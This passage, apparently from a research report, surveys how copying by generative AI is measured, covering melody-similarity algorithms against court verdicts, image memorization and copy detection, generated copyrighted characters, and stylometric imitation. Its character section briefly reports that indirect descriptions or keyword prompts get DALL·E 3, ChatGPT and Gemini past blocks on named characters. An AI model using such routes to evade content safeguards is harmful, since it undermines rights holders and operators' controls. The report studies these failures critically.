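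Weighting patterns by rarity only partly matches the law. A pattern can be rare in pop but common in folk songs or hymns, and the database might not include "Jolly Old Saint Nicholas". Even with a complete database, a low weight only reduces a common pattern's effect on the score, whereas a court disregards the pattern.

### How well the algorithms predicted verdicts

Pendzich and Müllensiefen tested eight measures on 20 decided cases about melody, 7 of which the plaintiff had won. The best version classified 18 correctly. Savage and colleagues tried PMI on the same cases and, with a cut-off of 50%, classified 16 correctly. Of the 13 pairs below the cut-off, 11 had ended without a finding of infringement, and 5 of the 7 above it had ended with one.

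Yuan, Cronin and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases*, doubled the sample to 40 cases from 1915 to 2018, 30 of them from the United States. They included disputes over lyrics and rhythm as well as melody. They tested PMI and Musly, a program that compares the overall sound of recordings, and collected similarity ratings from 28 people who heard the disputed passages in full.

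The last column of the table shows what a program would have scored by always answering "no infringement":

| Method | Cases | Correct | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare patterns, best version | 20 | 90% | 65% |
| PMI | the same 20 | 80% | 65% |
| PMI | 40 | 75% | 55% |
| Musly | 40 | 68% | 55% |
| Average listener rating, full audio | 40 | 83% | 55% |

All the methods did better than always answering "no", but the margins are small for so few cases. PMI's first result was 16 correct answers out of 20, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, and always answering "no" might do as well.

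The 83% for listeners came from averaging their similarity ratings and then choosing the best cut-off. When Yuan and colleagues asked individual listeners directly whether the second song infringed the first, their answers agreed with the courts only 57.9% of the time. The listeners were reluctant to find infringement, and the averaging and cut-off corrected for that. This suggests that they were better at ranking the pairs by similarity than at judging each pair for infringement.

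PMI's scores did correlate with the ratings of 23 other listeners (0.77) when the listeners heard only the melodies, played on a synthesized piano in the same key and at the same tempo. With full recordings, the correlation fell to 0.41. Musly's scores had almost no correlation with the ratings in either condition, although the program had done well in general tests of musical similarity.

The largest disagreement between PMI and the listeners was over George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" and the Chiffons' "He's So Fine". More than half of the notes match, but people who heard the recordings rated their similarity below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge relied on the matching notes and concluded that Harrison had copied the tune subconsciously. In *Vargas v. Pfizer*, by contrast, two drum tracks sounded nearly identical and had no melody to compare. The plaintiffs lost because the rhythm was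 so common that the defendants could have created it independently.

### How performance changes what listeners hear

People's average ratings of full recordings predicted court verdicts better than their ratings of the melody alone. Yuan and colleagues had expected the opposite, since courts have traditionally cared most about melody. This may mean that courts also respond to the overall sound of a recording, even if the plaintiff owns only the composition.

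The law professor Jamie Lund tested that possibility in 2011 with songs from two lawsuits. In the United States, a composition and a recording of it have separate copyrights. A jury deciding whether one composition copies another should therefore ignore the tempo, key, instruments and style of the performances. But most jurors can't read sheet music, so they have to judge the compositions from recordings.

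Lund had one group of people hear a pair of songs in similar performances, while another group heard the same compositions in performances that differed in key, tempo, style and instrumentation. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, reports the results for one pair: 86% of listeners found the songs substantially similar when the performances were similar, but 85% found that they were not when the performances differed.

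*Music Copyright Project*, a description of the experiment, indicates that the effect was strong for the two songs in *Swirsky v. Carey*, a suit over Mariah Carey's "Thank God I Found You". It was weaker for "Feelings" and "Pour Toi", whose melodies are nearly identical. Performance style may therefore matter most when the compositions are moderately similar, which is also when a court most needs a reliable judgment. Two pairs of songs are too few to establish that pattern.

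The same effect could distort judgments of AI-generated music. Listeners might think a model that imitates a singer's voice and production has also copied the tune, and they might not notice a melody that a model reproduced in another genre. A tester could check for this by playing both melodies on the same instrument, as Yuan and colleagues did.

*Understanding Human Perception of Music Plagiarism Through a Computational Approach* (Hwang and Hwang, 2024), posted online in January 2026, proposes a larger experiment to measure the effects of melody, rhythm and chords separately. Hwang and Hwang plan to compose five piano tracks of about 30 seconds each and alter each element by roughly 0%, 30%, 50% or 100%. Excluding the version with nothing changed and the one with everything completely changed leaves 62 combinations. Each participant would hear 15 pairs, rate their similarity and say whether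 one plagiarizes the other. The proposal has no participants or results yet, so it provides no evidence about which element matters most. Using new compositions would prevent familiarity with the songs from influencing the ratings, but the design leaves out timbre, the quality of sound that distinguishes a piano from a guitar.

### Why agreement with verdicts is weak evidence

The cases that reach a verdict are an unusual sample. People rarely pay for a trial they expect to lose, so they tend to settle or drop the clearest cases. The sample of 40 includes one clear case of the kind that is usually missing, in which two Japanese songs had identical choruses and the publisher of the second apologized and dismissed its songwriter. Such pairs would be easy for an algorithm. In an earlier experiment by the same team, listeners were almost always right about pairs of unrelated songs but agreed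 with courts on only 50–60% of disputed pairs. An algorithm's accuracy on litigated songs may therefore underestimate its accuracy on ordinary comparisons.

Other choices could make the algorithms look better than they are. Yuan and colleagues left out cases that depended on whether the shared material was protectable, such as those where both songs resembled one in the public domain. Musicologize's *Are computers really better at judging copyright infringement cases than humans?* questions this exclusion and also objects to comparing melodies alone, since a melody is less informative without its harmony. The first objection is more serious, because a high count of matching notes is most misleading in cases like *Gray v. Hudson*, and a test that omits many of them can't show how often this happens.

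Verdicts can also depend on facts that comparing the songs wouldn't reveal. In *Selle v. Gibb*, the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love" closely resembled an unpublished song by Ronald Selle, but the Bee Gees won because Selle couldn't show that they had access to his song. PMI classified the pair wrongly, though it may have measured the melodies accurately. Savage and colleagues attribute all four of PMI's errors to such circumstances. That is reasonable for Selle's case, but explaining errors after the verdicts are known doesn't make the method a better predictor. Some of its correct predictions could also have matched the verdicts because of facts unrelated to the melodies.

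Even the yes-or-no labels are sometimes doubtful. Yuan and colleagues count *Swirsky v. Carey* as a finding of infringement, although the Ninth Circuit had only reversed a ruling that ended the case before trial. They also include "Blurred Lines", while acknowledging that experts still dispute the verdict. The two songs' signature phrases have a PMI of about 45%, which is not significantly higher than expected for random melodies in the same scales.

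The cut-off also matters for that score, which is below the 50% that Savage and colleagues used but about level with the 44.6% that Yuan and colleagues found to work best for their 40 cases. Yuan and colleagues chose that cut-off using the same verdicts they were predicting, so their 75% accuracy is probably higher than it would be on new cases. The same problem affects Musly, the listeners' 83% and the 90% for rare patterns, where Pendzich and Müllensiefen also picked the best of eight measures. A fairer test would fix the measure and the cut-off before applying them to new lawsuits.

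Few new lawsuits are available for these comparisons. Savage and colleagues reused the 20 older cases, and 17 of the 40 cases in the latest study had already appeared in the team's previous one. A newer collection has 116 machine-readable court cases, but only 32 ended in a finding of infringement.

### Learning melodic similarity from audio

PMI and the rare-pattern method need a transcription, which is hard to produce automatically when several instruments play at once. In *MelodySim*, Lu, Geist and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to compare recordings directly. There are too few real plagiarism cases to train on, so they made artificial ones from 1,568 songs in MIDI, a file format that stores notes and instruments instead of sound.

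For each song, a program identified the melody and produced three variations meant to keep the tune but change most of what a listener hears. It replaced instruments, removed some of the accompaniment, split long notes in two, and rearranged chords or broke them into single notes. It then turned the result into audio and changed the key by up to four semitones and the tempo by up to 10%.

The network learned from sets of three ten-second clips: an anchor a, a variation p of the same passage, and a clip n from a different song. An existing audio model converted the clips into numbers, from which the new network calculated an embedding for each. If d is the distance between two embeddings, training reduced this quantity:

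loss = max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 1, 0)

The loss is zero when the different song is at least 1 unit further from the anchor than the variation is. A final component turns the difference between two embeddings into a score from 0 to 1.

To compare whole songs, the program scores every clip of one against every clip of the other and counts scores above 0.5 as matches. It reports plagiarism if more than 20% of the clips in both songs have a match. The grid of scores also shows where the similar passages are, which could help a musicologist decide what to transcribe.

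The network classified 97% of pairs correctly on 78 songs it had not seen in training. It identified essentially all the variations but also flagged 6% of the unrelated pairs. At that rate, checking one generated song against a catalogue of 1,000 unrelated songs would produce about 60 false alarms.

The test was also fairly easy. One in seven matching pairs compared a song with itself, and the rest compared variations of one song that shared much of the same structure. In a check with 12 listeners, the variations scored 4.53 out of 7 for melodic similarity, while unrelated songs scored 1.90. But the variations also scored higher for similarity in everything other than melody, at 3.94 compared with 2.27 for unrelated songs. The network could therefore have learned to recognize the accompaniment as well as the tune. Lu and colleagues suspect something similar, because whole stretches of a song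 matched where only the repeats of a melody should have.

A harder test would pair different melodies over the same accompaniment, and the same melody over different chords. Lu and colleagues have not tested the network on real plagiarism cases. The network also does not weight rare patterns more heavily, so two recordings of "Ring Around the Rosie" should match as strongly as two recordings of an original tune.

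## Measuring copied pictures and visual characters

Image measures compare pixels or embeddings because pictures don't divide into words or notes that a program could match one by one. Some of these measures reliably find a particular picture even after someone has cropped or recolored it. They are much less reliable at detecting a known character that a model has put into a new picture.

### What each measure responds to

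Suppose the source work is an illustration of a heron in a yellow raincoat, standing at the end of a pier at dusk with a lantern in its beak. A digital copy is a grid of pixels, each with one number for red, one for green and one for blue. If a and b are two pictures of the same size, each with d numbers between 0 and 1, then:

pixel distance = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

Identical pictures have a distance of 0. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports that saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG file changes it by only about 0.02. The paper mostly uses a distance of 0.15 or less as its threshold for near copies. But if the raincoat covers a tenth of the illustration, changing it from pure yellow to pure blue gives a distance of about 0.32, so the recolored picture would not count as a near copy. Cropping shifts every pixel and can make the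 distance as large as that between unrelated pictures. The measure can also match pictures that differ in an important way. Erasing a small yellow heron that covers 2% of a white page gives a distance of about 0.08, so the blank page would count as a near copy.

Pixel distance also changes little when a picture is blurry, although people notice blur at once. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, is closer to what people see. It runs both pictures through a neural network built for another task, such as naming objects, and compares the numbers inside the network:

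LPIPS = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σᵢⱼ ‖wₗ ⊙ (xₗᵢⱼ − yₗᵢⱼ)‖²

Here xₗᵢⱼ and yₗᵢⱼ are the two pictures' values in layer l of the network at position (i, j), Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of that layer's grid, and wₗ is a set of weights. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights using a collection of 484,000 human judgments, most of them about which of two distorted patches looked more like the original. The patches were only 64 pixels wide so that people would judge fine detail instead of subject matter. The judgments are therefore weak evidence of whether two whole pictures show the same character. Because LPIPS compares the same position in both pictures, a large crop or a new pose should also increase the distance.

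SSCD (self-supervised copy detection) is an embedding made for finding copied images. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022) counts two images as copies only if they come from the same two-dimensional source image, so a second drawing of the heron is not a copy of the first. In training, a program alters each picture by flipping, cropping, recoloring or blurring it, or by adding text and emoji. The network learns to give altered versions of one picture similar embeddings, and to give different pictures dissimilar embeddings even if they show the same kind of thing.

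Semantic embeddings respond to what a picture shows. CLIP learned from pictures with captions, while DINO learned from pictures alone. Either should place the illustration near other pictures of herons on piers, whoever made them. From the way the measures work, one would expect these results:

| Compared with the illustration | Pixel distance | LPIPS | SSCD | CLIP or DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
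| A crop | No match | Probably no match | Match | Match |
| The same picture with a blue raincoat | No match | Uncertain | Match | Match |
| The heron redrawn sitting down | No match | No match | Probably no match | Match |
| The same heron driving a tram | No match | No match | No match | Uncertain |
| A photograph of a real heron on a pier | No match | No match | No match | Probably match |

The last two rows show a problem with using a semantic threshold to detect copied characters. A threshold low enough to flag the heron on the tram would probably also flag the photograph, which copies nothing.

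Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, found a similar contrast when they compared ten embeddings. One test kept only a patch covering about a fifth of the original picture, and a generative model painted the rest. On a 0-to-100 scale that rewards ranking true matches first, SSCD scored 96 and CLIP scored 9. When the task was to find other pictures of the same thing, such as a landmark or a product, CLIP scored 62 and SSCD scored 31.

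Pizzi and colleagues warn that SSCD may match different photographs of the same landmark, is imprecise for images made up entirely of text, and can miss a copy that fills a small part of a collage. *MONET* (2026), which used SSCD to remove 5.22 million near-duplicates from its large training dataset, shows false matches between pictures built on the same template, with scores of 0.91 and 0.92 out of 1.

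Combining measures doesn't necessarily solve these problems. In *RLCP*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2024) add a CLIP score to an LPIPS score and present the sum as a counterpart to the Ninth Circuit's extrinsic and intrinsic tests. They tested the sum on ten paintings and found that it distinguished identical pairs from different ones more clearly than either score alone. However, identical pairs are the easiest case for any measure, and neither score includes the extrinsic test's filtration step.

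### Near copies of training pictures

The best-known image generators of 2022 were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. Different noise normally leads to a different picture. Nasr and colleagues reasoned that if many runs of one prompt give nearly the same picture, the model has probably memorized it. They tested Stable Diffusion, an open model, as follows:

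1. They took the captions of the 350,000 training pictures with the most duplicates, since models are more likely to memorize these.
2. They generated 500 pictures from each caption, or 175 million in total.
3. They flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical. To stop plain gray backgrounds from causing matches, they cut each picture into 16 tiles and used the distance between the least similar pair.
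4. They compared the flagged pictures with the training pictures, using the limit of 0.15.

This produced 94 near copies. A manual check of the 1,000 highest-ranked pictures found 13 more, although the paper gives the total as 109. The method therefore succeeded for about 0.03% of captions, even though the researchers had chosen the captions most likely to work.

Of the extracted pictures, 58% were photographs of a recognizable person and 17% showed products for sale. Ordinary product photographs get only thin copyright protection, so a measure this strict fits the law fairly well for them.

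The same procedure extracted 23 (2.3%) of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures from Imagen, a Google model. Nasr and colleagues conclude that Imagen memorized much more than Stable Diffusion. The two rates exaggerate the difference, because most of the 350,000 pictures tested on Stable Diffusion had fewer duplicates than the top 1,000. A test on unusual pictures is better evidence. Imagen reproduced 3 of 500, each of which appeared only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000.

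A fixed limit failed completely on small models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures. Even at a distance of 0.05, nearly all the matches were plain blue skies or green landscapes. Nasr and colleagues therefore divided the distance by what was normal for that kind of picture:

relative distance = distance to the closest training picture / (0.5 × average distance to the 50 closest)

In one of their examples, a generated sky was 0.06 from its closest training picture but about as close to many others, so its relative distance was about 2. A memorized picture was slightly further from its match, at 0.07, but almost every other training picture was more than 0.2 away, so its relative distance was about 0.7. With this correction, they found 1,280 memorized pictures, or 2.5% of the collection. The correction discounts a resemblance that many works share, much like giving less weight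 to common melodic patterns. A related adjustment, which subtracts a picture's average similarity to a set of background pictures, raised SSCD's score on a standard copy-detection test from 61.5 to 72.5.

Somepalli and colleagues studied how often copies appear without such a targeted search. They gave Stable Diffusion 9,000 captions chosen at random from its training data and used SSCD to compare the outputs with 12 million training pictures. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5. They saw a lot of copying among these, including outputs that reused only the background of a training picture.

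The 1.88% could be too low, because the search covered less than 0.6% of the training data and so missed, for example, a copy of Munch's *The Scream*. It could also be too high, because it counts all pictures above a similarity threshold, not only confirmed copies. When the same team tested a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, the highest-scoring outputs were very similar to training pictures but never exact copies. Scores there stayed below 0.65 and were highest for theater curtains, peacocks and bananas, which tend to look much the same from one photograph to the next.

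None of the 9,000 outputs matched the picture whose caption was used as the prompt, but certain phrases led the model to copy other pictures. Adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a description produced one particular sofa about 20% of the time. A test that compares each output only with the picture whose caption was the prompt would have missed all of this copying. People can also write prompts to elicit a particular trademark. Haviv and colleagues note that Getty Images got Stable Diffusion to generate the Getty trademark by imitating the exact grammar of Getty's captions.

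The 0.03% and the 1.88% therefore measure different things. The first is the share of heavily duplicated pictures that someone could extract in 500 attempts, and the second is the share of ordinary outputs that resemble any of 12 million pictures. Neither figure describes the generators of 2026. Nasr and colleagues found that memorization varied widely with a model's size, training time and data, all of which have changed since.

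### Characters in new pictures

When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, the result was clearly him, but even the closest training pictures were more than 0.3 away, so they didn't count it as memorized. A model can learn a cartoon character in the same way. Its training data may contain thousands of pictures of Nintendo's Mario. The cap, mustache and overalls recur in nearly all of them while the pose and background change, so the model can learn the design without storing any one picture. Removing duplicates from the training data wouldn't prevent this, because the pictures aren't duplicates.

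He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, measured whether generated characters were recognizable, rather than the distance between images. They chose 50 popular characters, including Mario, Batman and Elsa, and tried to get image generators to draw them from prompts that didn't name them. In one method, GPT-4 described each character's appearance in about 60 words. In another, GPT-4 listed 50 keywords, and a program kept those that appeared most often with the character's name in LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures. The two words "videogame, plumber" were enough to produce Mario consistently.

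A vision-language model, GPT-4V, then looked at each picture and said whether it contained a copyrighted character and which one. The score, called DETECT, is the number of the 50 characters that it recognized. These are the results for Playground v2.5, an open model:

| Prompt | Characters recognized, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Name | 30.3 |
| Name with one letter replaced | 8 |
| Name with three letters replaced | 1 |
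| 60-word description | 21.0 |
| Five keywords from LAION | 19.7 |

The figures with decimals are averages over several runs. For descriptions, the paper's main text gives a higher rate of about 48%, or 24 characters.

Prompts that use only a character's name give the clearest evidence that the model learned the designs in training. The name "Mario" doesn't mention a red cap or overalls, so the model must have learned them, although "Batman" does describe part of the design. Descriptions are weaker evidence, because an illustrator who had never seen Mario might draw something recognizable from 60 words about his clothes and mustache. As with CopyBench, there is no counterfactual baseline to show how often that would happen. The short keyword prompts avoid much of this problem, and they produced nearly as many characters as the full descriptions.

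Commercial services may block prompts that name a character. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 blocked the names but still accepted some descriptions. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *AMCR* that ChatGPT and Gemini can generate protected characters from indirect prompts. Their examples show that the safeguards can fail, but not how often.

To check GPT-4V's answers, six of the researchers labeled 200 pictures. GPT-4V agreed with the majority on 82.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.65 out of a maximum of 1. When the question named the character to look for, accuracy fell to 69%, perhaps because the name suggested the answer. On 50 further characters, GPT-4V was right 80% of the time when the question didn't name the character.

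That accuracy is enough to show large differences but not small ones. He and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the prompts to avoid copyrighted characters, which reduced the count for Playground from 30.3 to 14.3. Adding a negative prompt, a list of things the generator should avoid, with the character's name and ten keywords reduced the count to 4.3. An error rate of 17.5% would mean almost nine wrong answers in 50 pictures, so the true count could differ considerably from 4.3, though the overall reduction is clear.

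A court would also ask a slightly different question from whether a character is recognizable. The list includes Cinderella, Snow White and Thor, who are much older than the studios' versions of them. A generated Cinderella could be recognizable from the fairy tale without copying Disney's design. When He and colleagues wrote, the *Steamboat Willie* version of Mickey Mouse was in the public domain, while by their account the later one with white gloves was not. A detector that labels both "Mickey Mouse" can't tell them apart. Systems such as CopyJudge, which use a model to compare two specific pictures, can at least take the relevant version as their reference.

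### Estimating how unusual a picture is

Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, approach the problem from the other side. Instead of looking for a source work, they estimate how far a picture is from what a model usually draws for the same prompt. If c is the picture, x the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are n pictures that the model generates from x, then:

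originality(c | x) = (1/n) × Σ d(c, yᵢ)

The distance d is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two CLIP embeddings. Chiba-Okabe and Su tested this on a picture of Mario, using 40 samples per prompt from SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. The picture's originality was high for the prompt "a mustachioed character", since most of the samples didn't look much like Mario. It fell as the prompts added details of his clothes and build. Results were similar for Winnie the Pooh and with another embedding, DINOv2.

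The program can use the same calculation to choose less specific outputs. It generates several pictures and shows the user only the one with the lowest average distance to the others. Suppose the prompt "a heron in a raincoat" produces three ordinary herons and one copy of the heron on the pier. If the ordinary herons are 0.2 from one another and 0.5 from the copy, each has an average distance of 0.3 and the copy has an average of 0.5, so the program shows an ordinary heron.

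But suppose the model has memorized the illustration so thoroughly that three of the four pictures are copies, 0.1 from one another and 0.5 from the ordinary heron. Each copy then has an average distance of about 0.23, and the program picks a copy. Chiba-Okabe and Su found a real case of this with SDXL, which draws Mario so often for "an Italian plumber" that the picture of Mario scored as less original than the model's typical output. The estimate is therefore least reliable where memorization is strongest. Its baseline should be the range of pictures that people make, but it uses the model's own outputs, which are a distorted sample of that range.

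To reduce this problem, they combined the method with prompt rewriting in a system called PREGen. It rewrites the prompt in 20 different ways, generates a picture from each with a negative prompt, and outputs the most typical one. They tested it on the same 50 characters with three open models:

| | Names | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 28.0–41.3 | 13.3–13.7 |
| Rewriting and negative prompt | 1.3–6.7 | 0.7–1.3 |
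| PREGen | 0.3–3.3 | 0–1.0 |

The figures are the number of characters recognized out of 50, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. PREGen's pictures matched the details of the user's prompt less closely than those from rewriting alone. The further improvement is also small compared with the detector's likely errors. Without protection, Playground drew 39.3 of the 50 characters from their names in this study, compared with 30.3 in He and colleagues' test. Chiba-Okabe and Su used a newer judge, GPT-4o, which may explain part of the difference. Counts from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the model and characters are the same.

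A low originality score can make copying less likely, but a high score isn't evidence of copying, because an entirely new design for a heron would also score high. The program would discard that design along with the copies. The score also applies to the picture as a whole, so it doesn't show which features are unusual or whether any of them came from an existing work.

*AMCR* addresses the related problem that a score for a whole picture can miss a small copied part, such as a logo on a shirt. Its system first uses a language model to split the prompt into parts, such as subject, clothing and setting, and to replace phrases whose CLIP embeddings are close to those on a list of protected names and features. As the picture forms, the system finds regions that resemble a protected reference picture by using the generator's attention maps, which show how strongly each region relates to each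 word of the prompt. It then steers the generation away from the reference picture.

This should make a copied logo easier to find, because the rest of the picture no longer dilutes the score. But the system needs a reference picture of everything it must protect. A single illustration of the heron on the pier may not be enough for the system to recognize the same bird seen from behind, driving a tram.

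## Measuring imitation of style

For measurement, style consists of the features that stay roughly constant across an author's or artist's works while the content changes. For example, an illustrator might draw a heron with a raincoat and lantern in one picture and a lighthouse and a bowl of fruit in others, all with the same scratchy outlines and dull greens.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, express this with two probability distributions. One, Cₐ, describes what author a tends to write about. The other, Sₐ(t | c), describes which passages t the author would write about a given content c. Published texts combine the two:

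Tₐ(t) = ∫ Sₐ(t | c) dCₐ(c)

Researchers can't observe an author's style directly, only the author's texts, so a score meant to measure style can easily reflect the author's favorite subjects.

### Counting function words

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, traditionally uses features that depend little on the subject, such as sentence length and the frequency of function words like "the" and "but". The Osgood passage at the start of the report averages 13.8 words per sentence, the Hester passage 13.0 and the Wim passage 17.3. Osgood and Hester each use "and" three times, while Wim doesn't use it. By these measures, Hester, which keeps only the style, is correctly rated closer to Osgood than Wim is. But the close paraphrase averages 14.0 words per sentence, also close to Osgood's average, because it follows the original sentence by sentence. Fifty words are also far too few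 for reliable frequencies.

For longer texts, a standard measure is Burrows's Delta. It compares how often n common words occur in texts A and B, and divides each difference by the word's standard deviation σ across many authors, so that very frequent words don't dominate:

Delta = (1/n) × Σ |fᵢ(A) − fᵢ(B)| / σᵢ

Here is an invented example with four words, in uses per 1,000 words:

| Word | σ | Osgood's author | Imitation | Another comic writer |
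|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 8 | 63 | 59 | 51 |
| and | 5 | 38 | 33 | 28 |
| but | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5.5 |
| which | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

The imitation is (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75 from Osgood's author, and the other comic writer is 2.0 away. Whether 0.75 is close depends on how much the author varies. The imitation is almost within the normal range if two of the author's own stories are typically 0.7 apart, but not if they are typically 0.3 apart.

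Language models have a recognizable style. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) cites earlier work using Burrows's Delta in which model outputs clustered tightly, apart from more varied human writing. A model's imitation can therefore move toward its target style and still be closer to other machine-written text than to the target.

A newer method replaces the word counts with a small language model for each author. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on each of eight authors and found that each model predicted new text by its own author best. Such a model also learns an author's recurring names and places, so its predictions can be good for reasons other than style.

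### Authorship embeddings

An authorship embedding comes from a network trained to place texts by the same author close together and texts by different authors further apart. People often return to the same subjects, so the network can partly succeed by recognizing those subjects instead of style. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes how Anna Wegmann and colleagues tried to fix this using Reddit posts. They trained the network to tell an author's posts from someone else's in the same conversation, where the subject is little help.

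*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) compared six embeddings on Amazon reviews by 2,144 people. No reviewer had two reviews in the same product category, which limits how much a shared topic could make one person's reviews look alike. With the best embedding, a version of LUAR, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between reviews by different people. A threshold of 0.265 best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs. A same-author pair was closer than a different-author pair about 96% of the time.

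Wegmann's embedding scored 88%, the lowest of the six. The others may have scored higher by using content that carries over between reviews of different products, such as mentions of a reviewer's family, but differences in training could also explain the gap. The best distance cutoff ranged from 0.12 to 0.40 across the six embeddings, so distances from different embeddings aren't directly comparable.

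Gupta and Ishihara then asked six language models available in January 2026 to imitate 100 reviewers, giving them a sample of each reviewer's writing. Most models had difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but it reused sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors did. Style scores therefore need an accompanying check for verbatim overlap to distinguish skillful imitation from copying.

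The researchers had picked reviewers with unusually consistent styles, and consistency was the best predictor of a successful imitation, so ordinary writers may be harder to imitate. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models struggled to imitate everyday authors. More determined attempts can do better, and Gupta and Ishihara cite a study in which attacks on authorship-verification systems succeeded in up to 78% of impersonations.

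### Measuring the style of pictures

Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) introduced the main method for pictures in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*. They searched the captions of 12 million pictures for the names of artists, movements and media. After removing duplicates with SSCD, they were left with 511,921 pictures with 3,840 style tags.

Somepalli and colleagues then trained CLIP further so that pictures sharing a tag would have similar embeddings. They also trained it to match altered versions of the same picture, as SSCD does, but used only flips, rotations and resizing. They left out recoloring and blurring because these teach a network to ignore color and texture.

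They call the result CSD (contrastive style descriptors). To score a picture y against an artist a, a program averages the embeddings f of the artist's n pictures and multiplies the average by the embedding of y:

score(y, a) = f(y) · (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ)

Somepalli and colleagues looked at generated pictures for 96 artists and hypothesized that a score below 0.5 means the artist's style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. They gave no error rates for these thresholds.

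In a test on 80,096 paintings by 1,119 artists, the painting that CSD ranked closest to a given painting was by the same artist 64.6% of the time. CLIP scored 59.4% and SSCD 36.0%. Gram matrices, an older style measure that records which visual features occur together anywhere in a picture, scored 25.9%. Many of CSD's mistakes were between similar painters, such as Monet and Sisley or Picasso and Braque. The test didn't control for subject, so some of the correct matches may have come from similar subjects, such as two riverbanks, rather than similar style.

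CSD was less accurate on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. When the prompt gave only an artist's name, the closest picture in the tagged collection had that artist's tag 24.5% of the time. When the prompt also specified a subject, the rate fell to 10.8% for women, 6.4% for houses and 4.9% for dogs. Either the generator imitates artists less well when the subject is unusual for them, or CSD had been relying on the subject to identify the artist.

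Somepalli and colleagues point out that artists who scored high without a fixed subject also tended to score high when the subject was a woman. They take this as evidence that CSD captures style more than content. But many of the artists mostly painted women, so their averages would resemble a picture of a woman in any style, which weakens the evidence. A later measure, *DiffSim* (2024), uses the internal features of a diffusion model and needs no training on style labels.

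### What readers preferred

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had people judge imitations of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three chatbots and 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programs received the same instructions for imitating an author: 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of what a new passage of up to 450 words should contain.

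For 30 living authors, the researchers also bought the complete works and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They left out the original passages that the writers and models had to recreate.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts without knowing which was AI-generated, and the writers never judged their own. For style, readers also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt that better captured its voice. The table shows how often they chose the AI excerpt:

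| | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Style, trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| Style, general readers | 51% | 80% |
| Quality, trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| Quality, general readers | 57% | 70% |

The paper's headline results are odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the odds ratio is (p / (1 − p))², so the trained writers' 74% gives an odds ratio of 8.16. The percentages for prompted AI come from reversing this formula.

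Fine-tuning also made the text harder to recognize as AI-generated. One detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The failures Gupta and Ishihara found with simple prompts may therefore not occur in models trained on an author's books.

Both excerpts in a pair had the same content specification, so a difference in subject can't explain the preference. But each fine-tuned model supplied only one excerpt, so the results for individual authors are unreliable. Readers also saw no excerpts imitating other authors of the same genre, so they could have preferred a generally literary voice rather than the particular author's style.

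To check for copying, the researchers compared the outputs with the original passages and found ROUGE-L scores between 0.16 and 0.23. These scores make long verbatim copying unlikely, but they don't rule out close paraphrase, since the reworded report of the cannery fire also scored 0.16. GPT-4o may also have seen the passages before the fine-tuning.

The paper's acknowledgments name no funder. The paper presents the preferences as evidence that imitations could take sales from authors, an argument aimed at the lawsuits over AI training. OpenAI responds to this kind of claim in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the authors' case against the company. It argues that copyright doesn't protect against competition from new, non-infringing works. The memorandum doesn't list the study among its authorities.

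Repeating the prompted part of the experiment with ChatGPT would now be harder. Keverenge (2026) reported in July, in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*, that ChatGPT declines to write in a famous author's exact style and offers to capture "broad qualities" instead. A low style score for such a prompt could reflect this policy rather than the model's ability.

### Separating style from subject

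A style classifier is most likely to rely on subject matter when the writers it compares write about different things. Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues (2025), in *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts*, fine-tuned models to write like Dickens, Austen, Melville and others, and scored the sentences with a classifier trained on the novels. They consider this a reliable alternative to human judges. But a classifier could distinguish Melville from Austen quite well using words about ships, which reflect Melville's subject rather than his style.

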